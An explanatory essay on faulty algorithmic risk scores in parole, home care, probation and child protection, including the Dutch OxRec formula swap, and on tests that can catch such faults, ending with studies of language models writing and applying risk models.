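In 2024 Calvin Alexander was 70 and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences in Louisiana. He is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair. With a parole hearing due in September, he had learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, and his daughter had made up a room for him. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to say he was no longer eligible, according to an investigation by ProPublica and Verite News.

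Alexander could not go before the parole board because his TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) score put him at moderate risk of reoffending, and a law that took effect that August limits hearings to prisoners rated low risk. TIGER mostly uses facts about a prisoner's past, including the crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. The score did not include anything Alexander had done in prison to improve himself. Parole violations weigh heavily in it, and he had violated parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

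He was told he could do nothing to change the result. The corrections department declined interviews and did not answer questions about the tool. Sheryl Ranatza, the chair of the parole board, said in a statement that the governor's reforms would "enhance public safety".

Without knowing what probabilities "moderate" covers, it is hard to say that the score was absurd for a man in his condition, in the sense that no competent person could have chosen it. The facts were available, and any parole board would have considered them, but they rule out less than they did for the paralysed man in the invented assault example. Someone who is nearly blind can still sell drugs, drink or miss a curfew. His age is a stronger reason to think the score was too high, since reoffending falls steeply in later life. A board member might well have thought so and released him.

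A debatable rating was so damaging because of the new law. Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, said it was meant to direct addiction counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners most likely to return. For that purpose, an inflated score would have sent a 70-year-old to some classes he did not need, but under the new law it could keep him in prison for another five years. The law also cancels the hearing at which somebody would have seen that he uses a wheelchair.

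Louisiana had used TIGER in parole decisions since 2018, but board members could override it. In 2021 they considered Alonzo Allen, who had the same score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. A warden praised his work in prison, and one board member asked whether TIGER might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. By the time ProPublica interviewed him, he had kept a steady job and obeyed his parole conditions for nearly four years, though one success does not prove that his score was wrong.

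About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some would be ineligible for parole anyway. Between August and mid-December 2024 the state cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores. Monthly releases on parole fell from an average of 32 in 2023 to six, but the law also requires a unanimous vote and a longer clean disciplinary record, so TIGER is not the only cause of the drop. The board's caseload had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, although the bill's author, Patrick McMath, had argued that the bill would make an overloaded system more efficient.

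Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude prisoners from parole. Several legal scholars thought the law might be unconstitutional. One of them, Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago, argued that parole eligibility has traditionally been part of the sentence, so removing it because of a score that a prisoner cannot lower looks like a retroactive increase in punishment.

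### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours. Now an assessor went through a long questionnaire, and the software used some of the answers to place each person in a category with a fixed number of hours. The algorithm did not predict anything, so it was more like Indiana's eligibility software than a risk score.

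Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas who represented people with similar cuts, collected odd results from their assessments. In one he described, the assessor had recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but no nurse deciding how much help the person needed would take it to mean they needed less. It is unclear how many hours, if any, the person lost because of that answer.

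The lawsuits also exposed faults that recipients could not have found by reading their own assessments. The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. A separate coding error, which affected people with cerebral palsy, produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours.

State officials defended the algorithm as more objective and consistent than the nurses. In 2018 a state judge struck it down because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change, and the state later replaced it. The ruling helped everyone the algorithm had scored, but Arkansas could have won on that point with the same faulty algorithm if it had given proper notice.

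### One answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form

COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts and prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 it rated Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a strong record of rehabilitation, as high risk, and the parole board refused to release him. Rodríguez compared his form with those of other prisoners and believed the mistake was an evaluator's "yes" to a question about whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. He had gone years without an infraction.

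He asked for a correction and did not get one. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar who publicised the case, explained that the company treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he could point to the wrong answer but could not prove that it mattered. In a logistic regression, a yes answer with a weight of 0.1 would raise the predicted odds of reoffending by about a tenth, while a weight of 2 would multiply them by more than seven. The board released him in 2017 after a later hearing.

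Whether this was an absurd error depends on both the answer and how much it affected the score. The words "appear" and "notable" leave an evaluator some room for judgement, but very little when the person has a long clean record. If correcting the answer would have moved him out of the high-risk group, the score was plainly an absurd error. Otherwise, the answer was absurd, but the score may still have been a fair reading of everything else.

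### From single cases to a rate

These stories don't show how common such errors are. Clinicians, pharmacists and other users searched American prescription databases 1.4 billion times in 2023, according to American Medical Association figures that Awesome Capital reproduces. Kathryn's experience is equally compatible with an absurd score in one search in a million, which would mean 1,400 a year, and in one search in a thousand, which would mean 1.4 million.

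The journalist who reported Kathryn's story for WIRED in 2021 told it again in The New York Times three years later, so anyone counting articles would count her case twice. Both articles say only that the dogs' prescriptions seem to have raised her score, but people who retell the story may leave out that uncertainty.

Reporters also have reason to choose the most striking example. A healthy 45-year-old with Alexander's TIGER rating would also be denied a hearing, but his case would make a weaker opening for an article. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often the ignored fact is as visible as a wheelchair. Scores that are too low are also likely to be missing, because a patient who gets the prescription has no reason to ask about the score. Those errors tend to surface only after a disaster, as with the child deaths in Illinois.

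Case reports also underrepresent mundane technical faults. A person with cerebral palsy in Arkansas could see that her care hours had fallen, but she could not have told whether a coding error or a harsh policy was responsible until a lawsuit established the cause.

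## Inspections and official reviews of tools in use

Inspectors can open the software and recalculate scores that nobody has questioned, whereas someone who complains about a risk score has usually seen only their own. In the Netherlands, such a check showed that a probation tool had been giving wrong percentages since 2018, often in favour of the person assessed.

### OxRec's swapped formulas

Three Dutch probation organisations, which work as one service, advise prosecutors and courts about suspects, prisoners and other convicted people. For each advisory report, staff had to fill in the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), which estimates the chance of reoffending within one or two years. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) revealed faults in the service's use of OxRec in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the February 2026 report of its first investigation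 of algorithms.

The Dutch version of OxRec uses 13 facts about a person, including age, sex, time in detention, work, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse. It gives separate sets of percentages for any new offence and for violent offences. For any offence, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high. For violent offences, the boundaries are 10% and 30%.

Researchers at Oxford had fitted the weights to data on 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch service adopted the tool, its developers tested it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands and found that it greatly overestimated reoffending. They lowered everyone's prediction by the same factor but kept the Swedish weights.

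The inspectors compared the service's program code with the published formulas and found three faults, all present since the launch in 2018:

1. The software used the prisoners' formula for people who were not prisoners, and the other formula for prisoners. This made the scores of non-prisoners too high and those of prisoners too low.
2. It classed anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. By luck, the first fault cancelled this one out, because the swap gave these people the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them.
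3. The weight for drug misuse in the general reoffending formula was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The third fault lowered drug users' scores slightly. OxRec is a Cox regression, a model of how quickly an event happens, in which a weight w multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^w. The correct weight multiplies the rate by 1.77 and the wrong one by 1.67. For a drug user whose correct two-year risk is 51%, the wrong weight gives about 49%, which changes the rating from high to medium. The swap had larger effects, so a drug user who was not in prison could still have received a score that was too high.

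### People scored as somebody else

The Dutch version of OxRec also produced errors because it left facts out. The original had a term for severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which raised the predicted risk. The Dutch test data had no information on such illness, so the developers ran the test as though nobody had it. The probation service then used the same version on individuals. Probation officers had no field for recording a client's psychosis, so a psychotic client got the same score as an otherwise identical person without it.

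The service did not want OxRec to distinguish by ethnicity, but the Dutch version kept the term for migration background rather than refitting the formula without it. The formula then treated everyone it scored as partly an immigrant, giving each person 30.75% of the term's weight. That figure was the share of people with a migration background in the Swedish prison data.

Filling a gap with an average or a zero can be reasonable when estimating how many people in a large group will reoffend, but it makes less sense for one person, who either has a psychotic illness or does not. Dropping a term properly requires refitting all the others, since each weight depends on what else is in the formula. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid also found that the Dutch definitions of 11 of the 13 facts differed from those used to derive the weights. For example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid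 work a month in the Swedish data, but the Dutch form also counted volunteering or looking after one's children.

### Recalculating 2.9 million imaginary people

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each one, they compared the risk calculated with the correct formulas and weights with the risk calculated the way the service's software did it.

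| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low | 75% of combinations | 58% of combinations |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | more than 15 points | about 5 points |
| Correct risk band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The percentage was never exactly right, although rounding removed some errors. The violence scores were less affected because the two formulas differ less for violent offences.

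News reports and politicians have given different figures for the share of cases affected. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gives about a quarter of recommendations. The full report doesn't include that figure, and its table gives 21% for general reoffending, so "about a fifth" is the better summary. The quarter may refer to combinations for which at least one of the two bands was wrong. With 21% wrong on one band and 6% on the other, that share must be between 21% and 27%, depending on the overlap.

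Neither figure is a share of actual advice. The 21% counts every possible combination once, regardless of how many people, if any, have it. Suppose a form allowed only ten combinations, two of which put people in the wrong band. The tool would misclassify 20% of combinations, but if those two described half of all clients, it would misclassify 50% of people. Staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The actual number of wrong bands a year could be well above or below 21% of that, which is about 9,200.

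For the same reason, it is uncertain whether most real errors were underestimates, as the press coverage suggested. Three of the four detention lengths on the form are six months or longer. A list of all combinations gives each length equal weight, so about three quarters of the imaginary people would be longer-term prisoners, the group whose scores the swap lowered. This may explain the 75%. The real caseload also includes suspects and people who have never been to prison. If they outnumber the longer-term prisoners, overestimates may have been more common.

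### The developer's reply

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, responded by email to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He wrote that the flawed predictions came from the software's local implementation, in which the original developers had no part. This is fair for the swap and the drug weight, since both formulas were correct in the published study. It fits the missing mental illness term less well, because that gap goes back to the Dutch validation, which the service had asked the developers to do. The developers also supplied the 30.75%.

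Fazel also thought the inspectors had overstated the effect. In a simulation of 100,000 people, his group found an average difference in predicted risk of about one percentage point. The inspectors' averages imply a typical error of 5.2 points for general reoffending (0.75 × 4.9 + 0.25 × 6.2), but only 0.9 for violent reoffending. The figures would agree if Fazel's was for violent reoffending, but the article does not specify. The gap could also arise because his simulation used a more realistic mix of people, or because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out in his average. Even a small average difference can put many people near the boundaries in a different risk band.

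Fazel argued that omitting mental illness could have only a minimal effect because no more than 3% of people in comparable samples have such a condition. That is a good argument about the tool's overall accuracy, but 3% of 43,500 scores a year is about 1,300. The tool includes a term for mental illness because the illness changes the estimate for those people.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

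OxRec had a serious fault, because the software used the wrong formula for whole categories of people, but most of the scores it produced were believable. The inspectors give the example of a person shown at 34% who should have been at 39%. Even an experienced probation officer could not tell from meeting a client that 34% was wrong. A score that was off by 15 points would usually still be one that some sensible colleague might defend. Few of the scores were therefore absurd errors in the sense that a competent worker would reject them on sight.

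Staff also had little chance to learn from results, because they often never found out whether a client reoffended. The software did not show them the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised or lowered a score. An officer who suspected an error would have had to look up the scientific paper and calculate the score by hand.

Speakers on the service's internal training podcast told staff that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, while urging them to use both the tool and their own assessment. An officer who believes this will probably conclude that the fault is theirs when a score looks odd. For cases where the tool gave a low risk and the officer thought it was medium, the speakers suggested checking whether the percentage was one or two points from the boundary and adjusting the professional judgement accordingly. The percentage was typically off by five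 points, which is more than the difference officers were told to check.

OxRec was the last step before the officer's final assessment, and its percentage and band went into the report automatically. Officers could depart from the result but had to give reasons. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid interviewed five officers. Some said that the score counted as much as their own estimate, that it left them with less to think through and justify, or that it could settle a doubtful case. Others said they still had to explain their assessment in full and could disagree with the score. The inspectorate saw a risk of automation bias in this arrangement, and of anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it.

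In 2023 and 2024, the officers' final assessment matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how many officers changed their minds, since two independent assessments of the same client will often agree. The other 22% come to about 9,600 disagreements a year. If officers were sensing the fault, they should have tended to rate prisoners higher than the tool did and non-prisoners lower in these cases. The service had no regular evaluation in which anyone might have looked for this pattern.

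People outside the service examined the tool, but they focused on questions other than whether it calculated scores correctly. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned that the neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The service and the responsible minister rejected the criticism, and the dispute remained about which facts the formula should include. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam later measured how strongly the score influenced officers' assessments, which did not require checking the software's calculations.

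A few basic tests could have found the swap before launch. For example, a programmer could have calculated one prisoner's risk by hand from the published formula and compared it with the figure on the screen. The inspectors found too few software tests to catch the error, no periodic checks against real reoffending and no single person or body responsible for the algorithms. Checks against reoffending would have worked only if they had separated prisoners from non-prisoners, because in the combined figures the overestimates for one group would have partly offset the underestimates for the other.

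### From discovery to pause

The inspectors told the service's directors about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn, according to the government's response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). It kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the inspectors' report came out. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, State Secretary Van Bruggen (2026) told an MP who had asked why the service didn't stop sooner that it first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of advice. At the usual rate of use, each month of preparation added about 3,600 scores, though those produced after the autumn correction no longer had the worst fault.

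During the pause, officers assess risk with a structured questionnaire and have a colleague review the result. The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking the whole implementation and investigating whether the neighbourhood and income items discriminate. In March 2026 the tool was still paused, and Van Bruggen expected to update Parliament in the autumn. It is unconfirmed whether the service has since resumed using it.

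Nobody knows how many sentences or releases the errors changed. Jessica Westerik, director of the largest of the three organisations, said in an interview that she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) records that the government answered no when asked whether there were known cases of people demonstrably punished more heavily because of an algorithm. That answer is weak evidence, because the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid also maintains that nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have advised with the correct score. The inspectors did find 97 published court rulings that refer to an OxRec estimate, all of them for general reoffending,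 the less accurate of the tool's two estimates. Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings, so judges must have seen the scores far more often.

### Impossible percentages in Illinois

An earlier American tool produced numbers that anyone could have found suspicious by adding them up, unlike in the Dutch case, where the code was wrong but the numbers looked reasonable. The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services used Rapid Safety Feedback, a program from the Florida non-profit Eckerd Connects, to identify children at risk of death or serious injury. In December 2017 the Chicago Tribune reported that the program had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90% or more of death or serious injury in the next two years, including 369 with a probability of 100%.

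If those percentages were probabilities, at least

0.9 × 4,100 = 3,690

of the children should have died or suffered a serious injury within two years. Counting the 369 at a full 100% raises the minimum to 3,727. According to the federal government's annual *Child Maltreatment* reports, abuse and neglect killed an estimated 1,750 children in the entire United States in 2016 and 1,720 in 2017, or 3,470 over the two years.

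The comparison is not exact, because the program's forecast included serious injuries. A closer one uses the deaths that the Illinois department's inspector general reviews, those of children whose families had recent contact with the department. There were roughly 100 of these a year, including deaths from illnesses and accidents. Even if all of the about 200 deaths over two years had been among the 4,100 children, nearly 3,500 of the others, or 85% of the whole group, would have had to be seriously injured for the forecasts to be correct. It is very hard to believe that any screening program could have found such a group.

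A caseworker might not have spotted this from a single file. A score of 92% for a baby with two earlier fractures and a violent stepfather could seem too high without seeming ridiculous. But a competent worker would reject a score of 100% as a probability, whatever happened to the child later, because no facts in a file make a future injury certain. The staff did notice that something was wrong. The Tribune described caseworkers overwhelmed by the number of alerts, while the program had given little warning about several children whose deaths made the news. The department's director stopped using the program because it did not seem to predict much.

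Earlier official criticism had concerned the purchase. An inspector general's review faulted the department for mismanagement because it had treated the deal as a grant instead of a no-bid contract. That was a legitimate complaint about public money, but whether a department follows purchasing rules doesn't determine whether the model it buys is any good.

Eckerd replied that the department's records were full of errors and that the scores were never meant as probabilities. If the scores were only meant to rank children, the department could have removed the percent signs and told staff to start with the highest scores, but with 369 children tied for first place, staff still would not have known where to begin. If the records were bad, the ranking was unreliable, and relabelling the scores would not have fixed it. Bamboo Health similarly defends its overdose score by saying that it only highlights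 similarities to people who died. Both developers expect users to know that a score means less than it appears to.

### Design choices in Allegheny County

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of Allegheny County's child protection tool by Marissa Gerchick, Tobi Jegede and colleagues. They focused on deliberate choices by the developers and the county, whereas the Dutch inspectors had mainly looked for mistakes in the code. They argued that these choices, which looked like technical details, were policy decisions.

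The tool's scores from 1 to 20 are ranks, each covering about a twentieth of the children in the data used to set the scale. The difference in risk between two scores therefore depends on how many children have similar risks. In an invented example, a child with a 6% chance of foster placement might score 10 and one with an 8% chance might score 12, while the step from 19 to 20 could take the risk from 25% to 45%. A worker who reads the scale as evenly spaced will overestimate the first difference and underestimate the second. The county also has to choose the score at which it labels a family high risk, because the data do not determine it.

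The auditors also objected to items that never expire. The formula could count whether a member of the household had ever been in the county jail or had dealings with certain other public services. Suppose such an item has a weight of 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. A father who spent one night in jail at 19 would still have the same increase at 40, after two decades without trouble. An experienced caseworker would probably give that night very little weight. Other facts could justify the resulting score, so it may not be absurd, but the family has no way to lower it.

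The audit's third subject was the county's rule of showing only a household's highest score. A family with scores of 19, 7, 6 and 5 appears as a 19, although its average is about 9. The ACLU objects that the county gave families no say when it chose this rule over others that would treat some families more leniently.

The county defends the tool as an aid to the staff who decide whether to investigate. They can depart from the score, and the investigators who later visit the family do not see it. The county has also replaced the model more than once since 2016, so a finding about one version may not apply to the next. The defence that staff can depart from the score relies on them recognising when a design choice has distorted it. They might well do so for a jail record that is 21 years old, if the screen shows that the record raised the score. They are less likely to notice the effect of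 ranks or thresholds, which change the scale itself.

### Faults that nobody would complain about

A prisoner had little reason to object to an OxRec score that was five points too low. If he had a psychotic illness that the formula ignored, the low score might have kept him from getting closer supervision or treatment, but he was unlikely to learn that from a percentage in a court report.

Glenn Rodríguez found the suspicious answer on his COMPAS form by looking at other prisoners' forms. A Dutch suspect could not have found the OxRec error this way, because the software had used the same wrong formula for every suspect and their reports would have been consistent. OxRec's formulas were public, unlike that of COMPAS, but its code was not. The inspectors needed the code, the design documents and the record of past versions to establish that the swap dated from 2018.

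Reading an agency's documents can also reveal problems when the calculations are correct. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found no coding errors in three points-based scales that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. On one of these, the STATIC-99R, "high" risk begins at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, compared with 50% on OxRec's general scale. The software shows officers only the STATIC-99R band, without the percentage. An officer used to OxRec could therefore think that a man with a 20% risk is more likely than not to reoffend, even though the band the man sees on his report would be correct.

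The Dutch recalculation did not use data from real people. The service has collected officers' answers since 2018, and the inspectors thought it could have used them to refit the model. Researchers could also use these data to run the right and wrong formulas on actual cases, count how many the wrong formula put in the wrong risk band, and check whether officers departed from those scores more often than from the rest.

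## Deliberate tests of models before and during use

Developers can look for absurd scores before a model is used on clients, either by reading its rules or by testing it on cases where the right answer is obvious. The best-known dangerous rule found this way comes from a pneumonia study in the mid-1990s.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. On one set of records, a neural network, which has too many interacting weights for anyone to read, had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

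Another method in the study was less accurate than the network but produced if-then rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. These patients did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

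The researchers assumed that the network contained the same pattern. They could have fixed that pattern, for example by removing the asthma item and retraining, but they held the network back because they had no way of knowing what other faulty patterns it contained. If pregnant women also got quick, aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had the asthma fault as well, but anyone could see the negative weight and change it.

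This caution meant accepting more ordinary mispredictions. With those AUCs, the network would put 14% of such pairs of patients in the wrong order, and the readable model, logistic regression, 23%. The network never went to trial, and nobody knows whether its hidden rules would have caused more deaths than its extra accuracy prevented.

### A curve for every factor

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model. Where logistic regression multiplies each factor by a weight, an additive model fits a curve to the data for each one:

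log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs of factors

Each f is a curve, and the model adds up the heights of the curves at the patient's values. In the pneumonia model, age contributes −0.27 up to about 50, roughly zero at 70 and +0.35 at 86. Going from 50 to 86 therefore adds 0.62, which multiplies the odds of death by about 1.9. The model has 46 single factors and ten pairs of factors, such as age with cancer. The pairs are shown as heat maps.

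A clinician can check that each of these 56 graphs rises where it should. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers in the 1990s had not noticed the last two effects. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these had the same cause as the asthma effect, but wanted to investigate before changing either graph.

For asthma, they suggest setting the curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma adds risk. Setting it to zero is the smaller change, but it still gives an asthma patient the same risk as an otherwise similar patient without asthma, which is probably too low. Redrawing the curve requires choosing a number that is not in the records. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) instead describes adding the missing factor behind the pattern and retraining the model, after which asthma by itself would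 probably raise the predicted risk.

The additive model's readability did not make it less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to read, and 0.843 for logistic regression. A model's size is a bigger obstacle to reading it. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of hospital readmission from 3,956 factors, and they examined its predictions for three patients instead of going through all its curves. Finding a bad rule in a model that large requires testing it.

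### Five tests on invented families

Suppose a child protection hotline uses a formula to estimate the chance that a family will be referred again within six months:

log-odds = −2.0 + 0.3 × earlier referrals + 0.8 × violent conviction − 0.9 × overdose − 0.05 × (carer's age − 30)

Conviction and overdose count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The negative weight for an overdose is the same fault as in the asthma example, because workers had investigated almost all calls about overdoses. In the table, the carer is 30 unless stated otherwise, and every unmentioned item is zero.

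| Test | Invented family | Result | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate from source records | Four earlier referrals and a conviction | Screen shows 23%; correct figure is 50% | A failed search returned no referrals |
| Change one fact | One earlier referral; tester adds an overdose | Risk falls from 15% to 7% | Overdose has the wrong sign |
| Try an extreme case | Carer of 85, alone with a newborn | 1%, compared with 12% for a carer of 30 | The age line continues far beyond the data |
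| Look for missing or impossible values | Carer's date of birth is blank | 38% instead of 12% | Software entered an age of 0 |
| Compare software versions | Two earlier referrals and a conviction | 35% before an update, 21% after | Someone typed 0.08 instead of 0.8 |

To recalculate a score, a tester works out the inputs from the original court or referral records and applies the formula in separately written code. Using the tool's own copy of the data would repeat any mistakes in it. This test catches failed searches, wrong weights and swapped formulas like those the Dutch inspectors found in OxRec. It doesn't catch bad rules, because a correct recalculation of the overdose case still gives 7%. It also doesn't catch false entries in the original records.

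The number of scores to recalculate depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects 2% of scores, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected score (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If it affects one score in 10,000, the tester would need a sample of about 30,000 for the same chance. Random checks are therefore a good way to find software faults but a poor way to find one-off mix-ups, such as the stranger's conviction in the newborn's file.

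A direction test changes one fact whose effect is not seriously disputed, keeps the others the same and checks whether the score rises or falls. In a plain logistic regression like this one, the sign of the fact's weight gives the answer for every family. In a more complex model, the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's, so the tester has to repeat the change for many cases and count how often the score moves the wrong way. The test catches reversed rules but can miss ones that are too weak, so a formula that lowered the paralysed man's risk of assault from 57% to 56% would pass.

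Testing a model on extreme cases shows what it does where it had little or no data. In the pneumonia model, risk appeared to drop after age 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to the tiny number of patients that old. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) fixed this by preventing the predicted risk from falling as age rises. Testers still have to think of the right extremes, and these tests will miss a fault that affects only ordinary 30-year-olds.

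The pneumonia records also showed an apparently impossible heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, because the hospitals had entered zero when nobody had measured it or when staff assumed it was normal. Nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model could still work as long as zero kept that meaning. If a new hospital also entered zero when a monitor failed, the model would score a patient with a heart rate of 160 as normal. A check for impossible values easily finds an age or a pulse of zero, but it would miss the failed referral search, because most families could plausibly have no earlier referrals.

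Comparing versions means running the same set of old cases before and after each update and explaining the largest changes in score. This takes little work and catches new mistakes before they affect anyone. It misses faults that were there from the start, so it would have missed OxRec's swapped formulas. Most scores will change slightly after retraining, so somebody has to decide how large a change needs an explanation.

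All five tests would miss a decisive fact that the tool has no input field for. A tester can still list such cases, confirm that the score does not change, and give the list to staff as examples of when to override the tool.

### Whether a sensible correction costs accuracy

Correcting a rule because it looks wrong is risky, since the data may be right and the experts mistaken. Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) give a useful example in *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*. They built a machine-learning model to predict whether early bladder cancer would return, using data from 435 patients in a British trial, 153 of whom had a recurrence. For each patient, they made one of seven factors a step worse and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Adding carcinoma in situ, a flat and aggressive form of early cancer, lowered the predicted risk in 90% of cases. Raising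 the tumour stage lowered it in 74%, by as much as 22 percentage points.

Logistic regression, a simpler model, was no safer. Its weight for carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 test runs, though anyone who looked at the weights could at least have seen the fault.

The usual checks did not reveal the fault in the machine-learning model. Its AUC was 0.718, compared with 0.723 when Abbas and colleagues refitted it so that a worsening in any of the seven factors could not lower the predicted risk. That difference is well within chance. After a standard adjustment, the faulty model was also well calibrated. Neither stage nor carcinoma in situ ranked in the top ten in a chart from SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the factors behind it. Abbas and colleagues say SHAP cannot detect the fault, but this is a slight overstatement. Their own figures show that SHAP's signed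 values pointed the wrong way for carcinoma in situ in almost every case, so anyone who checked the signs could have found the fault.

The correction had no downside, then, but it is less clear that it was right. In this trial, cancer did return less often in patients with a higher stage (28%) than in those at the lowest stage (45%). Abbas and colleagues think more intensive treatment is the most likely reason, but the trial had no measure of treatment separate enough from severity to test this. They also cite evidence that, in patients on long-term treatment, stage predicts progression and death, while recurrence depends more on the number of tumours and on earlier recurrences. If so, the doctors' expectation was right for progression and death, but not for recurrence.

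The AUC was equal because the unconstrained items made up for the loss of stage and carcinoma in situ, which had almost no influence under the new constraints. Abbas and colleagues removed the items that most directly repeat the same information, but any remaining item that tends to accompany severe disease could still lower a sicker patient's score. The direction test would not detect this because it changes one fact while holding the others constant.

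Accuracy on past records does not show which model is safer, because those records reflect the care patients received. If 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die with intensive care and 25% die without it, a model that gives them a 5% risk is right for an insurer who wants to forecast deaths under current practice. But if a hospital used the same model to send 1,000 of these patients home, 200 more of them would die. In the 2022 talk, Caruana likewise says that the uncorrected model is suitable for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

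A failed direction test is therefore a reason to find out why the risk looks low. If it is low because of care that patients could lose if they are scored as low risk, the rule needs correcting, even if measured accuracy falls. Otherwise the pattern may be worth keeping. In the readmission model, patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year had a lower risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, because many were dialysis patients whom staff saw once or twice a week. Patients are unlikely to lose dialysis because of a low readmission score, so correcting the pattern would probably just make the forecasts worse.

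### Language models that write risk models

Agencies may increasingly get their risk formulas from language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to draft short, readable checklists for clinicians, then checks that patients with higher scores had more bad outcomes. This check is useful, but the asthma rule would pass it because asthma patients did die less often.

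Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested directly for the asthma fault. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset and its purpose, and asked for code to make predictions. In the child welfare version, the records were synthetic hotline calls, and the tool needed to predict each family's risk if workers did not investigate. Code counted as correct if it trained only on screened-out calls, or if it included the screening decision as an input and set it to "screened out" for every prediction. Each model answered each version of the request 30 times.

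Six models tested in August 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got none of 169 child welfare answers right when the request gave no hint of the problem. Five newer models tested in September got 34 of 150 right. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 24 of the correct answers and Claude Fable 5.1 gave seven, while GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 together got three of 90 right. In a healthcare version, where the task was to predict patients' costs without a special care programme, the newer models got three of 150 right.

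The models did far better when the request explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions. With that explanation, the newer models got 1,345 of 1,350 answers right across child welfare, healthcare and job training. The models could evidently write the correct code, but a developer who has never heard of the problem is unlikely to include the explanation.

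Even without the hint, 86 of the newer models' 150 child welfare answers included a statement that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but their code did not account for this. Of those 86, 63 included an explicit warning that the code did not predict the risk without an investigation. A developer who copied the code and skipped the explanation could end up with something like the overdose rule in the table. Zhang and Coston did not run the code, and a language model graded the answers, though its grades matched one of the researchers' on 104 of the 105 newer-model answers in the main check.

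### Language models that judge cases

A language model can also read the case notes and estimate the risk itself. This could solve the problem of the missing field, because the paralysed man's medical letters would be part of the input. An easy test would be to submit his file with and without the letters and measure how much they lower the estimate. A current model would probably pass, but researchers have mostly studied other questions.

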